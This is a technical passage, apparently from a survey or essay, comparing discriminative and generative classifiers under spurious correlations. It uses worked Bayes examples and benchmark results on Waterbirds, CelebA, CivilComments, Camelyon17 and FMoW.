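The four views differ on whether training has the wrong target or fails to reach the right one. We can separate these possibilities by considering an ideal classifier that outputs the exact $p(y \mid x)$ of the training distribution. ERM with cross-entropy would produce this classifier given unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimisation.

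Suppose a set of blurred photographs is half waterbirds and half landbirds. The bird's visible shape (the core feature) matches the kind of bird in 80% of the photographs, and the background (the nuisance factor) matches it in 90%. The two are independent given the kind of bird, so a misleading background is equally likely whether or not the shape is misleading.

If a photograph shows a waterbird's shape against land, the probability that it is a waterbird is

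$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.09} = \frac{0.08}{0.08 + 0.18} \approx 0.31$$

The ideal classifier therefore predicts "landbird". By symmetry, it predicts "waterbird" for a landbird's shape on water, so its predictions always match the background. The shape affects only its confidence, which is 97% when shape and background agree and 69% when they conflict. Its accuracy is 90% on data like the training set, 50% if the correlation vanishes, and 10% if the correlation reverses. A classifier that used only the shape would be right 80% of the time in all three cases.

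If the correlation were reversed in some new settings and the rest resembled the training data, the ideal classifier would still be more accurate on average than one that ignored the nuisance factor, unless more than one setting in eight was reversed. This is consistent with the sceptics' finding that ordinary training on all the features usually does best.

Real networks can come close to this ideal. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on coloured MNIST digits whose shape matched the label 75% of the time. Their colour matched the label 85% of the time in the training data and 10% in the test data. A classifier that relied entirely on colour would score 85% in training and 10% on the test, and the network scored 86.4% and 14.5%. Closer agreement with the ideal classifier would have lowered its test accuracy further, so in a case like this the training procedure is not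 the main problem.

### Generative classifiers with unlimited data

A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$ instead. A waterbird's shape against land appears in $0.8 \times 0.1 = 8\%$ of the waterbird photographs and $0.2 \times 0.9 = 18\%$ of the landbird photographs. Bayes' rule turns these figures into the same 31% probability that the bird is a waterbird.

In any other example too, the two kinds of classifier would give the same prediction for every input that can occur in training if they had unlimited data and fit the training distribution exactly. Modelling how the input arose, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, therefore does not by itself remove the nuisance factor from the prediction.

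The two can differ if the models cannot represent the data exactly. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that assumes the features are independent given the label. They proved that, with unlimited data, logistic regression has no higher error than naive Bayes. In the bird example the independence assumption is true, so the two agree. Both add or subtract 1.39 for the shape and 2.20 for the background (the logarithms of 4 and 9), then convert the total into a probability.

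Suppose that the data record the beak and the feet as separate features, and that these always agree with each other. Naive Bayes then counts the same evidence twice. For a waterbird's shape against land, it compares $0.8^2 \times 0.1 = 0.064$ with $0.2^2 \times 0.9 = 0.036$ and gives "waterbird" a probability of 64%. Its predictions now match the shape, so it is less accurate than logistic regression on the training distribution but much more accurate if the correlation reverses. This robustness depends on which feature happens to be recorded twice. If it were the background instead, naive Bayes would give "waterbird" a probability of only 5%.

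A generative classifier can also be more accurate than a discriminative one on a small dataset, even if it would be less accurate on a large one. Ng and Jordan showed that, under certain conditions, naive Bayes, which is generative, needs a number of examples proportional only to the logarithm of the number of features to approach the error it would reach with unlimited data. Logistic regression, which is discriminative, may need a number proportional to the number of features itself. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extended this result from two classes to many.

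Modern image generators are also far from an exact fit. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) studied a generative classifier that converts an image into 256 tokens and predicts them one after another. In an exact model, the order of the tokens would not affect the probability of the whole image. But the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 67.0% with a single random order and 76.9% when the researchers averaged over 20 orders. Any difference in robustness between such a classifier and a discriminative one could therefore come from how each fits the data, even though both have the same target.

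### Separating the nuisance factor from the label

To get a different answer from the same data, a model has to represent the background separately and remove its link to the label:

$$\tilde{p}(y \mid x) \propto p(y) \sum_z p(x \mid y, z)\, p(z)$$

This formula replaces the $p(z \mid y)$ of an ordinary generative classifier with $p(z)$. In the bird example, each background then has probability 0.5 for either kind of bird, so the model compares $0.8 \times 0.5$ with $0.2 \times 0.5$ and gives "waterbird" a probability of 80%. Deep CAMA also assumes that the label and nuisance factor are independent. This assumption is false for the bird training data and lowers accuracy on the training distribution from 90% to 80%.

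A discriminative classifier can reach the same 80% if its training examples are reweighted. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) weight each example by $p(y)/p(y \mid z)$. In the bird example, photographs with a matching background get a weight of about 0.56 and the others a weight of 5. Among photographs of a waterbird's shape on land, the waterbirds now count for $0.08 \times 5 = 0.40$ and the landbirds for $0.18 \times 0.56 \approx 0.10$, so waterbirds make up 80% of the total weight. The improvement comes from knowing the background of each training photograph, whichever kind of classifier is trained. This supports the view that the choice of constraint matters more than the choice between modelling $p(y \mid x)$ and $p(x \mid y)$.

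Reweighting alone is not enough if a single feature mixes the label with the nuisance factor. The same paper gives an example with two noisy measurements, one of the label minus the nuisance factor and the other of their sum. In reweighted data, the first measurement helps predict the label. But if the nuisance factor later tends to be twice the label, that measurement becomes roughly minus the label, and the prediction goes wrong. Adding the two measurements cancels the nuisance factor. The researchers therefore look for a representation of the input such that, once it is known, the nuisance factor gives no further information about the label in the reweighted data. They prove that predicting from such a representation is never worse than ignoring the input, however the correlation between the label and the nuisance factor changes.

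Removing the background's influence also discards information that could be useful in a new setting. If the correlation reversed, a classifier adjusted for the reversal could use water as evidence of a landbird and be right 90% of the time. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) trains a discriminative model to predict the label and the nuisance factor together. It then applies the label-shift correction to the pair, estimating the pair's new frequencies from unlabelled inputs.

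The bird example shows how unlabelled photographs can contain this information. If the background matches the bird in a fraction $r$ of cases, shape and background agree in a fraction $a = 0.2 + 0.6r$ of them. That is 74% in training and 26% after a reversal, so someone who observed 26% could work out that $r$ had fallen to 0.1. This assumes that the shape is as reliable as before, since blurrier photographs would also change $a$.

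On coloured digits and chest X-rays, Sun and colleagues found that ERM performed worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, while the performance of invariant models stayed level. The adapted models did better than the invariant ones when the correlation was strong in either direction. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves that such adaptation can work without labels for the nuisance factor. The method needs a predictor based on stable features, and the other features must be independent of the stable ones given the label. With enough unlabelled inputs, the stable predictor need only be slightly better than chance.

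### Which feature is the nuisance factor?

Nothing in the bird data identifies the background as the nuisance factor. Suppose the photographs come equally from two parks. The shape might match the bird 80% of the time in both parks, while the background matches it 85% of the time in one and 95% in the other. Or the background might match it 90% of the time in both, while the shape matches it 75% of the time in one and 85% in the other. Pooling the photographs gives exactly the same distribution in both cases, so even unlimited pooled data could not show which feature would remain reliable in a third park. Knowing which park each photograph came from would distinguish the two cases.

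Lin and colleagues constructed an example of this kind and proved a general version. In their setting, any pooled distribution of inputs and labels could also have come from another process with different core features. To test the consequences, they made a second version of coloured MNIST in which colour was the core feature and shape was the shortcut. The table gives test accuracy after the shortcut's correlation with the label reversed.

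| Method | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to a biased network's mistakes | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL, which guesses the environments from an ERM model | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM did well on both, because no other method had information about where the examples came from. EIIL works when its first model relies on the shortcut, but not when that model relies on the core feature. Just Train Twice makes a similar assumption. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) reports the same difficulty with graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. Two methods that tried to infer the environments did worse than ERM when pooling made the core and spurious parts equally predictive.

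The problem is even harder with pixels, because the model must first find the features. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen point out that if an arbitrary non-linear process mixes hidden factors into an image, examples from a single distribution are generally not enough to recover them, even if the factors are independent. Recovering them requires further assumptions or richer data, such as several views of the same object or data from different environments. Deep CAMA gets some of this extra information from the developer, who specifies which images are clean. Without any such information, nothing ensures that a generative model will represent the background and the bird in separate variables.

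### When the core feature settles the label

If the photographs are sharp and the shape always matches the bird, the example becomes a perception task, and both the ideal classifier and a generative classifier fitted exactly to the same data ignore the background. Any remaining reliance on the background must come from limited data or from the training procedure, such as a preference for large margins. The training view was designed for this case and gives the better explanation of it.

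The ideal classifier still uses the background when the core feature is very reliable but imperfect. If the shape matches the bird 95% of the time, the classifier assigns "waterbird" a probability of 68% when a waterbird's shape appears on land. Its prediction now matches the shape, but the background still affects its confidence. A second nuisance factor that also matches the bird 90% of the time, independently of the first, would lower that probability to 19% if both pointed to "landbird". Several nuisance factors can therefore outweigh a core feature that is more reliable than any one of them.

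On the other hand, a core feature need not predict every label correctly for the ideal classifier to ignore the background. Suppose the photographs are sharp, but annotators mislabel 20% of them at random. The shape matches the recorded label only 80% of the time, as in the blurred photographs. Yet 80% of the pictures with a waterbird's shape carry the label "waterbird" whether the background is water or land, so the background adds nothing. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call such core features fully informative:

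$$Y \perp X \mid \Phi(X)$$

Here $\Phi(X)$ is the core feature. Labelling errors unrelated to gender would not make gender useful to an ideal classifier, which may help explain why margin control still improved accuracy on CelebA despite the mislabelled hair colours.

Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets labelled by people have fully informative core features, because annotators label the object and ignore its surroundings. They consider it a rare exception when an image is so blurred that annotators use the background. Their argument is plausible for Waterbirds, but less so for medical data, where a scan may leave doubt about a diagnosis that doctors reached by other means.

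With limited data, classifiers can differ in how much they rely on a shortcut, even when the core feature is nearly perfect. Li and colleagues compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a generative classifier that models each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The core feature was the label, 1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. The shortcut matched the label 90% of the time, and there were 1,024 irrelevant features. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression gave it substantial weight until it had thousands of examples.

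When they raised the noise in the core feature to 0.6, LDA became consistently worse than logistic regression, both on data like the training set and under the shift. Part of the reason is that LDA models the shortcut, which has only two values, as a bell curve. This roughly doubles the shortcut's influence. With unlimited data, LDA would misclassify about 37% of the examples where the shortcut is misleading, compared with 16% for the ideal classifier and 5% for one that used only the core feature. At the lower noise level, the core feature is so much stronger that this modeling error does no harm.

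### How four classifiers respond to shifts

The table shows how accurate each classifier would be on the blurred photographs after different changes, with unlimited training data. The nuisance-separated classifier models the background but treats it as independent of the label. In the second column, the share of waterbirds rises from 50% to 90%, and the figures in brackets include the correction for label frequency.

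| Classifier | Label shift | Background matches 50% / 10% of the time | Unseen backgrounds | Shape matches only 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly fitted | 90% (95%) | 50% / 10% | Training data do not determine it | 90% |
| Generative | 90% (95%) | 50% / 10% | Training data do not determine it | 90% |
| Nuisance-separated | 80% (90%) | 80% / 80% | 80% if the model extends correctly to the new backgrounds | 60% |
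| Core feature only | 80% (90%) | 80% / 80% | 80% if it still detects the shape | 60% |

The last column shows a changed mechanism, such as a worse camera that blurs the birds further. The classifiers that use the background do better in this case, because the background is as reliable as before. Ignoring a nuisance factor protects a classifier from changes in that factor, but makes it more dependent on the core feature. A developer has to judge which of the two is more likely to change.

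The ideal classifier is undefined for backgrounds that never appear in training. If no training photograph shows a desert, $p(x \mid y)$ is 0 for both kinds of bird in a desert, and Bayes' rule gives 0 divided by 0. A directly fitted classifier will still output something, but the training distribution does not determine which output is correct. The same is true of the shifted digits, so the question of the right target does not arise for them as it does for Waterbirds.

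Using the nuisance factor can cause errors even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, the core feature and the nuisance factor are both 0 or 1 in training, and the label equals the core feature. A linear classifier could give the core feature a weight of 1 and the nuisance factor a weight of 0.5, and predict 1 if the weighted sum exceeds 0.75. It makes no mistakes in training, however strongly the nuisance factor correlates with the label. If the nuisance factor is 2 in a new setting, the weighted sum is 1 even when the core feature is 0, so the classifier wrongly predicts 1.

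More training environments would not help if the nuisance factor was always 0 or 1 in them. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) would not help either. When the loss counts only errors, a classifier that makes no errors in any environment already satisfies IRM's constraint. For linear classification, Ahuja and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee good predictions if the core features can take values outside the range seen in training.

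## Do classifiers that model the whole input rely less on nuisance factors?

With unlimited data, generative and discriminative classifiers would use the background to the same extent, but they may differ when trained on limited data, as real networks are. Li and colleagues argue that a discriminative network can almost stop learning once the background predicts most of the training labels, whereas a generative network has to model the whole image and so must also learn what the bird looks like. They tested this on all the datasets described earlier except MNLI, and their generative classifiers did best under distribution shift on all five. The strength of this evidence depends on which classifiers they used for comparison.

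### Classifying with a generator

For images, Li and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. In training, the network receives an image $x$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

together with the image's label, and predicts the noise. The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ sets how much of the original image remains. To classify a new image, they add noise to it and run the network once for each candidate label. The size of the errors gives an estimate of the likelihood:

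$$\log p(x \mid y) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon, t}\Big[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon\|^2\Big] + \text{constant}$$

The classifier outputs the label with the smallest average error. If the image shows a gull, the network should predict the noise better when given the label "waterbird" than when given "landbird".

A single draw of noise gives an unreliable estimate, so Li and colleagues used 100 draws and reused the same ones for every label. A two-class problem therefore takes 200 runs of a large network for each image, while an ordinary ResNet needs one run. FMoW has 62 classes and took about 8,200 runs per image, including 400 extra for each of the five most promising classes. Li and colleagues call the amount of computation their method needs "currently impractically high".

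For text, they used an autoregressive language model, which predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. They put a special token for the label at the start of each comment, so that every later prediction depends on it:

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, y)$$

Small differences in token probability add up over a long comment. If each of 100 tokens is 2% more probable after the "toxic" token than after the "not toxic" one, the evidence for "toxic" is about 7 to 1. Classifying a comment takes only one run of the model per label, so compute is much less of a problem here than with images.

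Bayes' rule also requires $p(y)$. Li and colleagues include it in their general algorithm, but the two classifiers, as they describe them, choose the label with the highest likelihood. Leaving out $p(y)$ treats all labels as equally common, which favours the rarer ones.

### Results on the five benchmarks

Li and colleagues trained every classifier from scratch, without group labels. They chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, weighting each class equally. The discriminative image classifiers were ResNets of three sizes, and the discriminative text classifier was a transformer that reads the whole comment at once. Besides ERM, they tried Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and a method that balances the classes.

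The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Under shift" means worst-group accuracy for the first three datasets, accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17, and worst-region accuracy in later years for FMoW.

| Dataset | ERM, under shift | Best discriminative, under shift | Generative, under shift | ERM, in-distribution | Generative, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 | 88.8 | 96.8 |
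| CelebA | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 90.6 | 79.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 | 95.2 | 98.3 |
| FMoW | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 | 51.1 | 62.8 |

The gain on Waterbirds is very large, but the baseline is very weak. On data like the training set, ERM scored 88.8%, while a rule that used only the background would be right about 95% of the time. These networks apparently had not learned to recognize either birds or backgrounds very well from the 4,795 training photographs.

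On CelebA, balancing the classes achieves nearly all of the generative classifier's gain over ERM. It reached 68.9% accuracy on the worst group, and its in-distribution accuracy of 94.1% was higher than the generative classifier's. Blond people are the rarer class and blond men the smallest group, so anything that makes a classifier predict "blond" more often will probably help the worst group. If the generative classifier did leave out $p(y)$, part of its advantage may also come from predicting "blond" more often.

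On CivilComments, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank from 37 points to 18, but the in-distribution error rate more than doubled, from 9.4% to 20.2%. A website that moderates comments might not want a classifier that treats groups more evenly but makes many more mistakes overall.

Camelyon17 and FMoW are better evidence for generative classifiers, because accuracy rose both in and out of distribution. Balancing the classes made no difference on Camelyon17, so balancing cannot explain the gain there. But Camelyon17 mainly tests classifiers on slides with unfamiliar staining, so it provides less evidence about learned correlations.

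### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate in distribution usually do better under shift too, so researchers plot one accuracy against the other for many models and look for exceptions to the trend. A model has effective robustness if it is more accurate under shift than the trend predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. For example, if discriminative models with 90% in-distribution accuracy usually get 60% on the worst group, a new model with 90% in-distribution accuracy and 70% worst-group accuracy has 10 points of effective robustness.

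Li and colleagues found effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon17, where the results were noisy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers lay further along the same trend line as the discriminative ones. The largest gain in the table, on Waterbirds, therefore fits the simpler explanation that the generative classifier learned more about birds from the same photographs, and does not show that generative training gives special resistance to shortcuts.

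On datasets like CelebA and CivilComments, a classifier can also score higher on this measure without any change in the features it uses. If it predicts the rare label more often, its worst-group accuracy can rise while its average accuracy falls, which moves it above the trend. The generative classifier showed clear effective robustness only on the two datasets where it was less accurate than ERM in distribution.

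The results on two further datasets, Living-17 and Entity-30, are harder to explain in this way. Both come from BREEDS, a collection in which the test images show different subtypes of each class from the training images. The discriminative results came from the original BREEDS paper and included stronger image augmentation and adversarial training. The generative classifiers again lay above the trend, slightly on Living-17 and clearly on Entity-30. Like Camelyon17, these datasets test how classifiers handle unfamiliar examples, not whether they rely on a known shortcut whose correlation with the label changes.

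### Testing explanations for the gains

The proposed explanation is that generative training still gives a network something to learn at the point where a discriminative network has become confident. Li and colleagues checked this on CivilComments by measuring each example's gradient, or how strongly it changes the network's parameters. The minority group was toxic comments that mention Black people. In the discriminative network, the majority's gradients quickly fell to almost zero, while the minority's started high and eventually faded too. In the generative network, the gradients were similar for both groups and rose slightly during training.

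This matches Bayat and colleagues' account of memorisation, but it is weaker evidence that the generative network learned the core feature. Li and colleagues note that a generative network's gradient on a single example never disappears, because the network can always make that example more probable. It could do this by learning phrasing unrelated to toxicity.

In a more informative experiment, the researchers moved the label token from the start of the comment to the end, so that the same language model learned $p(x)$ and then $p(y \mid x)$. They compared this model with one trained only to predict the label.

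| What the language model learns | In-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $p(y \mid x)$ | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| $p(x \mid y)$ | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The model in the second row learned to predict the whole comment but did no better on the worst group. So modelling the whole input was not enough, and results for that group improved only when the model predicted the input from the label. This is surprising, because $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ and $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ are the same joint distribution. The difference must come from what is easy to learn in each order. A label at the end is one prediction among hundreds, and the model may need only an identity word to make it, whereas a label at the start can help the model predict every word that follows.

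The table also shows how much the choice of network matters. A discriminative transformer that read the whole comment at once scored 53.3% on the worst group, compared with 35.7% for the discriminative language model. The two had the same kind of objective, but the 17.6-point gap between them is larger than the 8.1-point gap between the transformer and the generative classifier.

Model size does not seem to explain the results. The generative text classifier was smaller than the discriminative transformer, with 42 million parameters against 67 million. For images, the diffusion model was much larger than the ResNet-50, with 395 million parameters against 26 million. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW only the first increase in size helped. But even the largest ResNet is several times smaller than the diffusion model, so this test does not compare models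 of equal size. Larger generative models did better on FMoW and CivilComments, but on Camelyon17 a small one did significantly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size.

The image classifiers also relied on some pretraining. The diffusion model works on images compressed by a network that had already been trained on other photographs. When Li and colleagues replaced this network with a linear compression fitted to each dataset, accuracy at the new hospital in Camelyon17 rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. That is still far above ERM's 32.2%, though the drop suggests that more than a third of the gain over ERM on Waterbirds depended on the pretrained compressor.

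They also generated images from the same noise with different versions of the CelebA model. A later version produced a blond man, which they take as a sign that the model had weakened the link between hair colour and gender. One sample is weak evidence, and a model can generate a feature without relying on it to classify. Image quality was a poor guide to accuracy, since the model already reached 90% class-balanced accuracy when its images had obvious flaws.

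### When the Gaussian classifier wins

The comparison of LDA, which models each class as a bell curve, with logistic regression gives a clearer view of when generative training helps. If the classes have means $\mu_{+1}$ and $\mu_{-1}$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, LDA classifies with the weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1} - \mu_{-1})$$

When the features are independent within each class, LDA weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its within-class variance. It therefore gives more weight to features that vary little within a class.

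In the artificial data, the core feature is 1 or −1 plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, so with unlimited data its weight is $2/\sigma^2$. The shortcut is $B$ or $-B$ and matches the label 90% of the time. Its class means are $0.8B$ and $-0.8B$ and its variance is $0.36B^2$, which gives a weight of

$$\frac{1.6B}{0.36B^2} \approx \frac{4.4}{B}$$

Multiplying this weight by the shortcut's value gives 4.4 or −4.4, whatever $B$ is. When $\sigma = 0.15$, the core feature typically contributes 89, so the shortcut hardly matters. When $\sigma = 0.6$, the core feature typically contributes only 5.6, so a misleading shortcut can often outweigh it. This is why LDA went from ignoring the shortcut to doing worse than logistic regression when Li and colleagues raised the noise.

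Logistic regression depends on different properties of the data, because on separable data it tends towards the maximum-margin solution. In the experiment with the reliable core feature, it put more weight than LDA on both the shortcut and the irrelevant features.

Li and colleagues mapped where LDA and logistic regression each did better, in what they call a phase diagram. They varied the scale of the shortcut and the amount of noise in the irrelevant features, using 32 training examples and about 1,000 features. With very noisy irrelevant features, LDA was usually better both in distribution and under shift, because logistic regression overfitted. With little noise, logistic regression was better on both. In a region between these two, logistic regression was better in distribution and LDA was better under shift. The reverse almost never happened. As the core feature became less reliable,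 LDA relied more on the shortcut and the noise.

The researchers then place each benchmark in a region of the diagram. Waterbirds and FMoW are in the region where the generative classifier is better on both measures, CelebA and CivilComments are in the region where it is better only under shift, and Camelyon17 is on the boundary between the two. But the researchers placed the benchmarks according to their results and did not measure noise or shortcut scale in real images, so the diagram does not yet predict which method will do better on a new dataset.

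Generative training helps most when a discriminative classifier fails to use a reliable core feature. In that case, the ideal classifier would also hardly use the shortcut. When the core feature is unreliable, as in many medical problems, this analysis gives no reason to expect a generative classifier to avoid the nuisance factor.

### Comparison with pretrained classifiers

Training from scratch keeps outside data from favouring either kind of classifier, but developers with only a few thousand photographs would normally start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) collects results for pretrained ResNet-50s. The table lists some of them beside Li and colleagues' results, as worst-group accuracy in per cent.

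| Classifier | Pretrained classifier? | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | None | 32.2 | 50.5 |
| Generative | No | None | 79.4 | 69.4 |
| ERM | Yes | None | 74.6 | 42.2 |
| MaskTune | Yes | None | 86.4 | 78.0 |
| Just Train Twice | Yes | For choosing settings | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| AFR | Yes | For choosing settings | 90.4 | 82.1 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Yes | For choosing settings and retraining | 92.9 | 88.3 |

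MaskTune hides the parts of each image that a first model relied on, then trains again so that the network has to use other features. AFR gives more weight to images that a first model got wrong.

On Waterbirds, pretraining alone raises ERM from 32.2% to 74.6%, within five points of the generative classifier. ImageNet contains dozens of kinds of bird, so a pretrained network has good bird features. On CelebA, pretrained ERM does no better than ERM from scratch, and the generative classifier does much better than both. MaskTune beats the generative classifier on both datasets without group labels, and it needs one run per prediction.

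In their one comparison with a pretrained network, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 on CelebA and found that pretraining helped but did not significantly close the gap in effective robustness. Choosing CelebA made this result more likely, since pretraining seems to help much less there than on Waterbirds.

Tuning also matters. Just Train Twice scored 32.9% on Waterbirds and 42.1% on CelebA in Li and colleagues' experiments, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% in the table above. In Puli and colleagues' experiments, which used pretrained networks but no group labels, it scored 71.7% and 53.3%. Pretraining therefore seems to account for most of the difference on Waterbirds, and group labels for most of it on CelebA. Withholding group labels is fair when nobody knows the shortcut in advance, but it disadvantages methods that depend on them.

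For text, the generative classifier scored 61.4% on the worst group of CivilComments, barely above the 60.7% that Puli and colleagues got by fine-tuning BERT with ERM and below what they got with their margin-control losses. Its advantage is clearer on Camelyon17, where its 90.8% is well above the 84.4% that Behnam and Wang reached with ACIA, although the two studies used different procedures.

### Using generators to train discriminative classifiers

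A generator can also supply combinations of class and nuisance factor that the training data lack, which are then used to train an ordinary classifier. Yazdan Parast and colleagues start with the images that an ERM model classifies most easily, which on Waterbirds are mostly birds on their usual backgrounds. They use a segmentation model to locate the bird and a diffusion model to replace it with a bird of the other kind, keeping the background unchanged. They discard the generated images that seem faulty, about 38% of them on Waterbirds, and retrain the network on the rest together with the original data.

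Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.6% to 93.0% on Waterbirds and from 42.2% to 85.8% on CelebA, although average accuracy on CelebA fell from 96.0% to 87.3%. The compute-intensive generator is needed only during training. But someone has to tell the segmentation model which part of the image to replace, which amounts to identifying the core feature. Group labels were also used to choose the method's settings.

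Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, supply the same kind of knowledge through pairs of images that differ only in the nuisance factor. They used Waterbirds-100, a harder version of Waterbirds in which every training image has the matching background. A ResNet-50 trained by ERM on these images scored 37.9% on the worst group. They then made 124 pairs by pasting birds onto the opposite background, and trained the network to process both images in each pair the same way. This raised the worst-group score to 86.3%.

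They also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the nuisance factor. Pairs with the same background and different birds raised worst-group accuracy from 62.7% to 86.7%. In Waterbirds-100, the bird and the background predict the label equally well, so a generative classifier trained only on those images would have no information about which of the two tasks was intended.

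Making good pairs is harder for faces. Surner and colleagues used an image editor to change the apparent gender of people in CelebA, but the edits sometimes changed the hair as well. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points across runs.

### Backgrounds, noise and adversarial changes

Large text-to-image models can classify images without further training, using the same procedure as before but with a caption in place of the label. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 2 in this way on 20 classes of ImageNet objects with altered backgrounds, and compared it with OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions and uses the same text encoder.

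| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Regenerated to suit the object's class | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The diffusion classifier lost 15 to 19 points when the background conflicted with the object, and OpenCLIP lost 6 to 7. When the background was removed, the diffusion classifier lost 10 points and OpenCLIP lost almost none. The same trends appeared in Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different design. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if modelling the whole image made a classifier rely less on the background.

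Fathi and colleagues blame the scoring rule, which adds up errors over the entire image, so a large background can affect the score more than a small object. They measured more error from the background than from the object at every noise level. This evidence is incomplete because error that is the same for every caption cancels out, and only differences between captions affect the prediction. But a related experiment with several objects in each picture also supports their explanation. When the largest object was irrelevant to the choice between two captions, the diffusion classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 59%, and OpenCLIP's from nearly 100% to 77%.

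The study does not directly contradict Li and colleagues. Stable Diffusion and OpenCLIP differ in training data as well as objective, and the diffusion classifier was less accurate to begin with. When the background changed colour or texture, OpenCLIP's error rate grew by a larger factor than the diffusion classifier's. But the results do show that a classifier built from a generative model can still rely on backgrounds.

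Evidence on text is mixed too. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of transformer, all trained from scratch, on nine classification datasets in 2,835 runs. With large networks and few examples, the generative models did better than a discriminative encoder, as Ng and Jordan's theory suggests. Their advantage shrank as the training set grew. Among the smallest networks, only the discriminative encoder benefited much from more data.

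They then corrupted the test sentences and measured how much corruption it took to reduce performance by 10%. Among the 12-layer networks, the encoder reached that drop when 51% of tokens were removed, and an autoregressive generative classifier like the one Li and colleagues used reached it at 38%. When random tokens replaced the originals, the figures were 32% and 29%. With full training data, the autoregressive classifier was also less accurate than the encoder on uncorrupted sentences.

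A text diffusion model was the most robust of the five in the 12-layer comparison, tolerating 54% removal and 36% replacement. Kasa and colleagues think this is because it is trained to recover hidden tokens, and so learns from damaged sentences. Their diffusion model predicts a hidden label from the text rather than comparing $p(x \mid y)$ across labels, so its robustness is little evidence about whether classifying with Bayes' rule helps.

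Random corruption differs from a shortcut because it damages core and nuisance features alike, and it can leave the correlation between an identity word and toxicity unchanged. Kasa and colleagues say their findings may not extend to distribution shift. They cite a study of synthetic brain images by Stanley, Forkert and Wilms (2025) as further evidence that generative classifiers tend to avoid shortcuts.

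Training on corrupted inputs may also explain some of the robustness of image diffusion models. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model. It resisted small adversarial changes better than a normally trained network and depended less on fine detail, which they link to training on noisy images. It still needed adversarial training to compete with the best defences.

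Classifying with a diffusion model takes more computation as the number of classes grows, so Huang and colleagues instead use diffusion features as an extra training signal for a discriminative network. This made adversarial training work better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Li and colleagues point out that in earlier work, resistance to adversarial changes has not carried over to other distribution shifts, so these gains are not evidence that the network relies less on nuisance factors such as the background or the hospital an image came from.

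### Whether causal direction explains the gains

Zhang and colleagues would expect a generative classifier to do better because it follows the process that produced the data. If this is the reason, the advantage should be larger when the label causes the input than when the input causes the label. Li and colleagues compared training objectives on fixed datasets, so they did not test this.

Their results on CivilComments even seem to go against the causal account. People wrote the comments before others rated them for toxicity, so the task is causal by Jin and colleagues' test. The model that learned $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ followed that order, but it did much worse on the worst group than the model that learned $p(x \mid y)$. The task could instead be anticausal if the writer's hostility shapes the comment and the rating only records that hostility. Camelyon17 fits the causal account more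 easily, because a tumour changes how tissue looks, and Behnam and Wang class the dataset as anticausal. But the two datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their gains to mean much.

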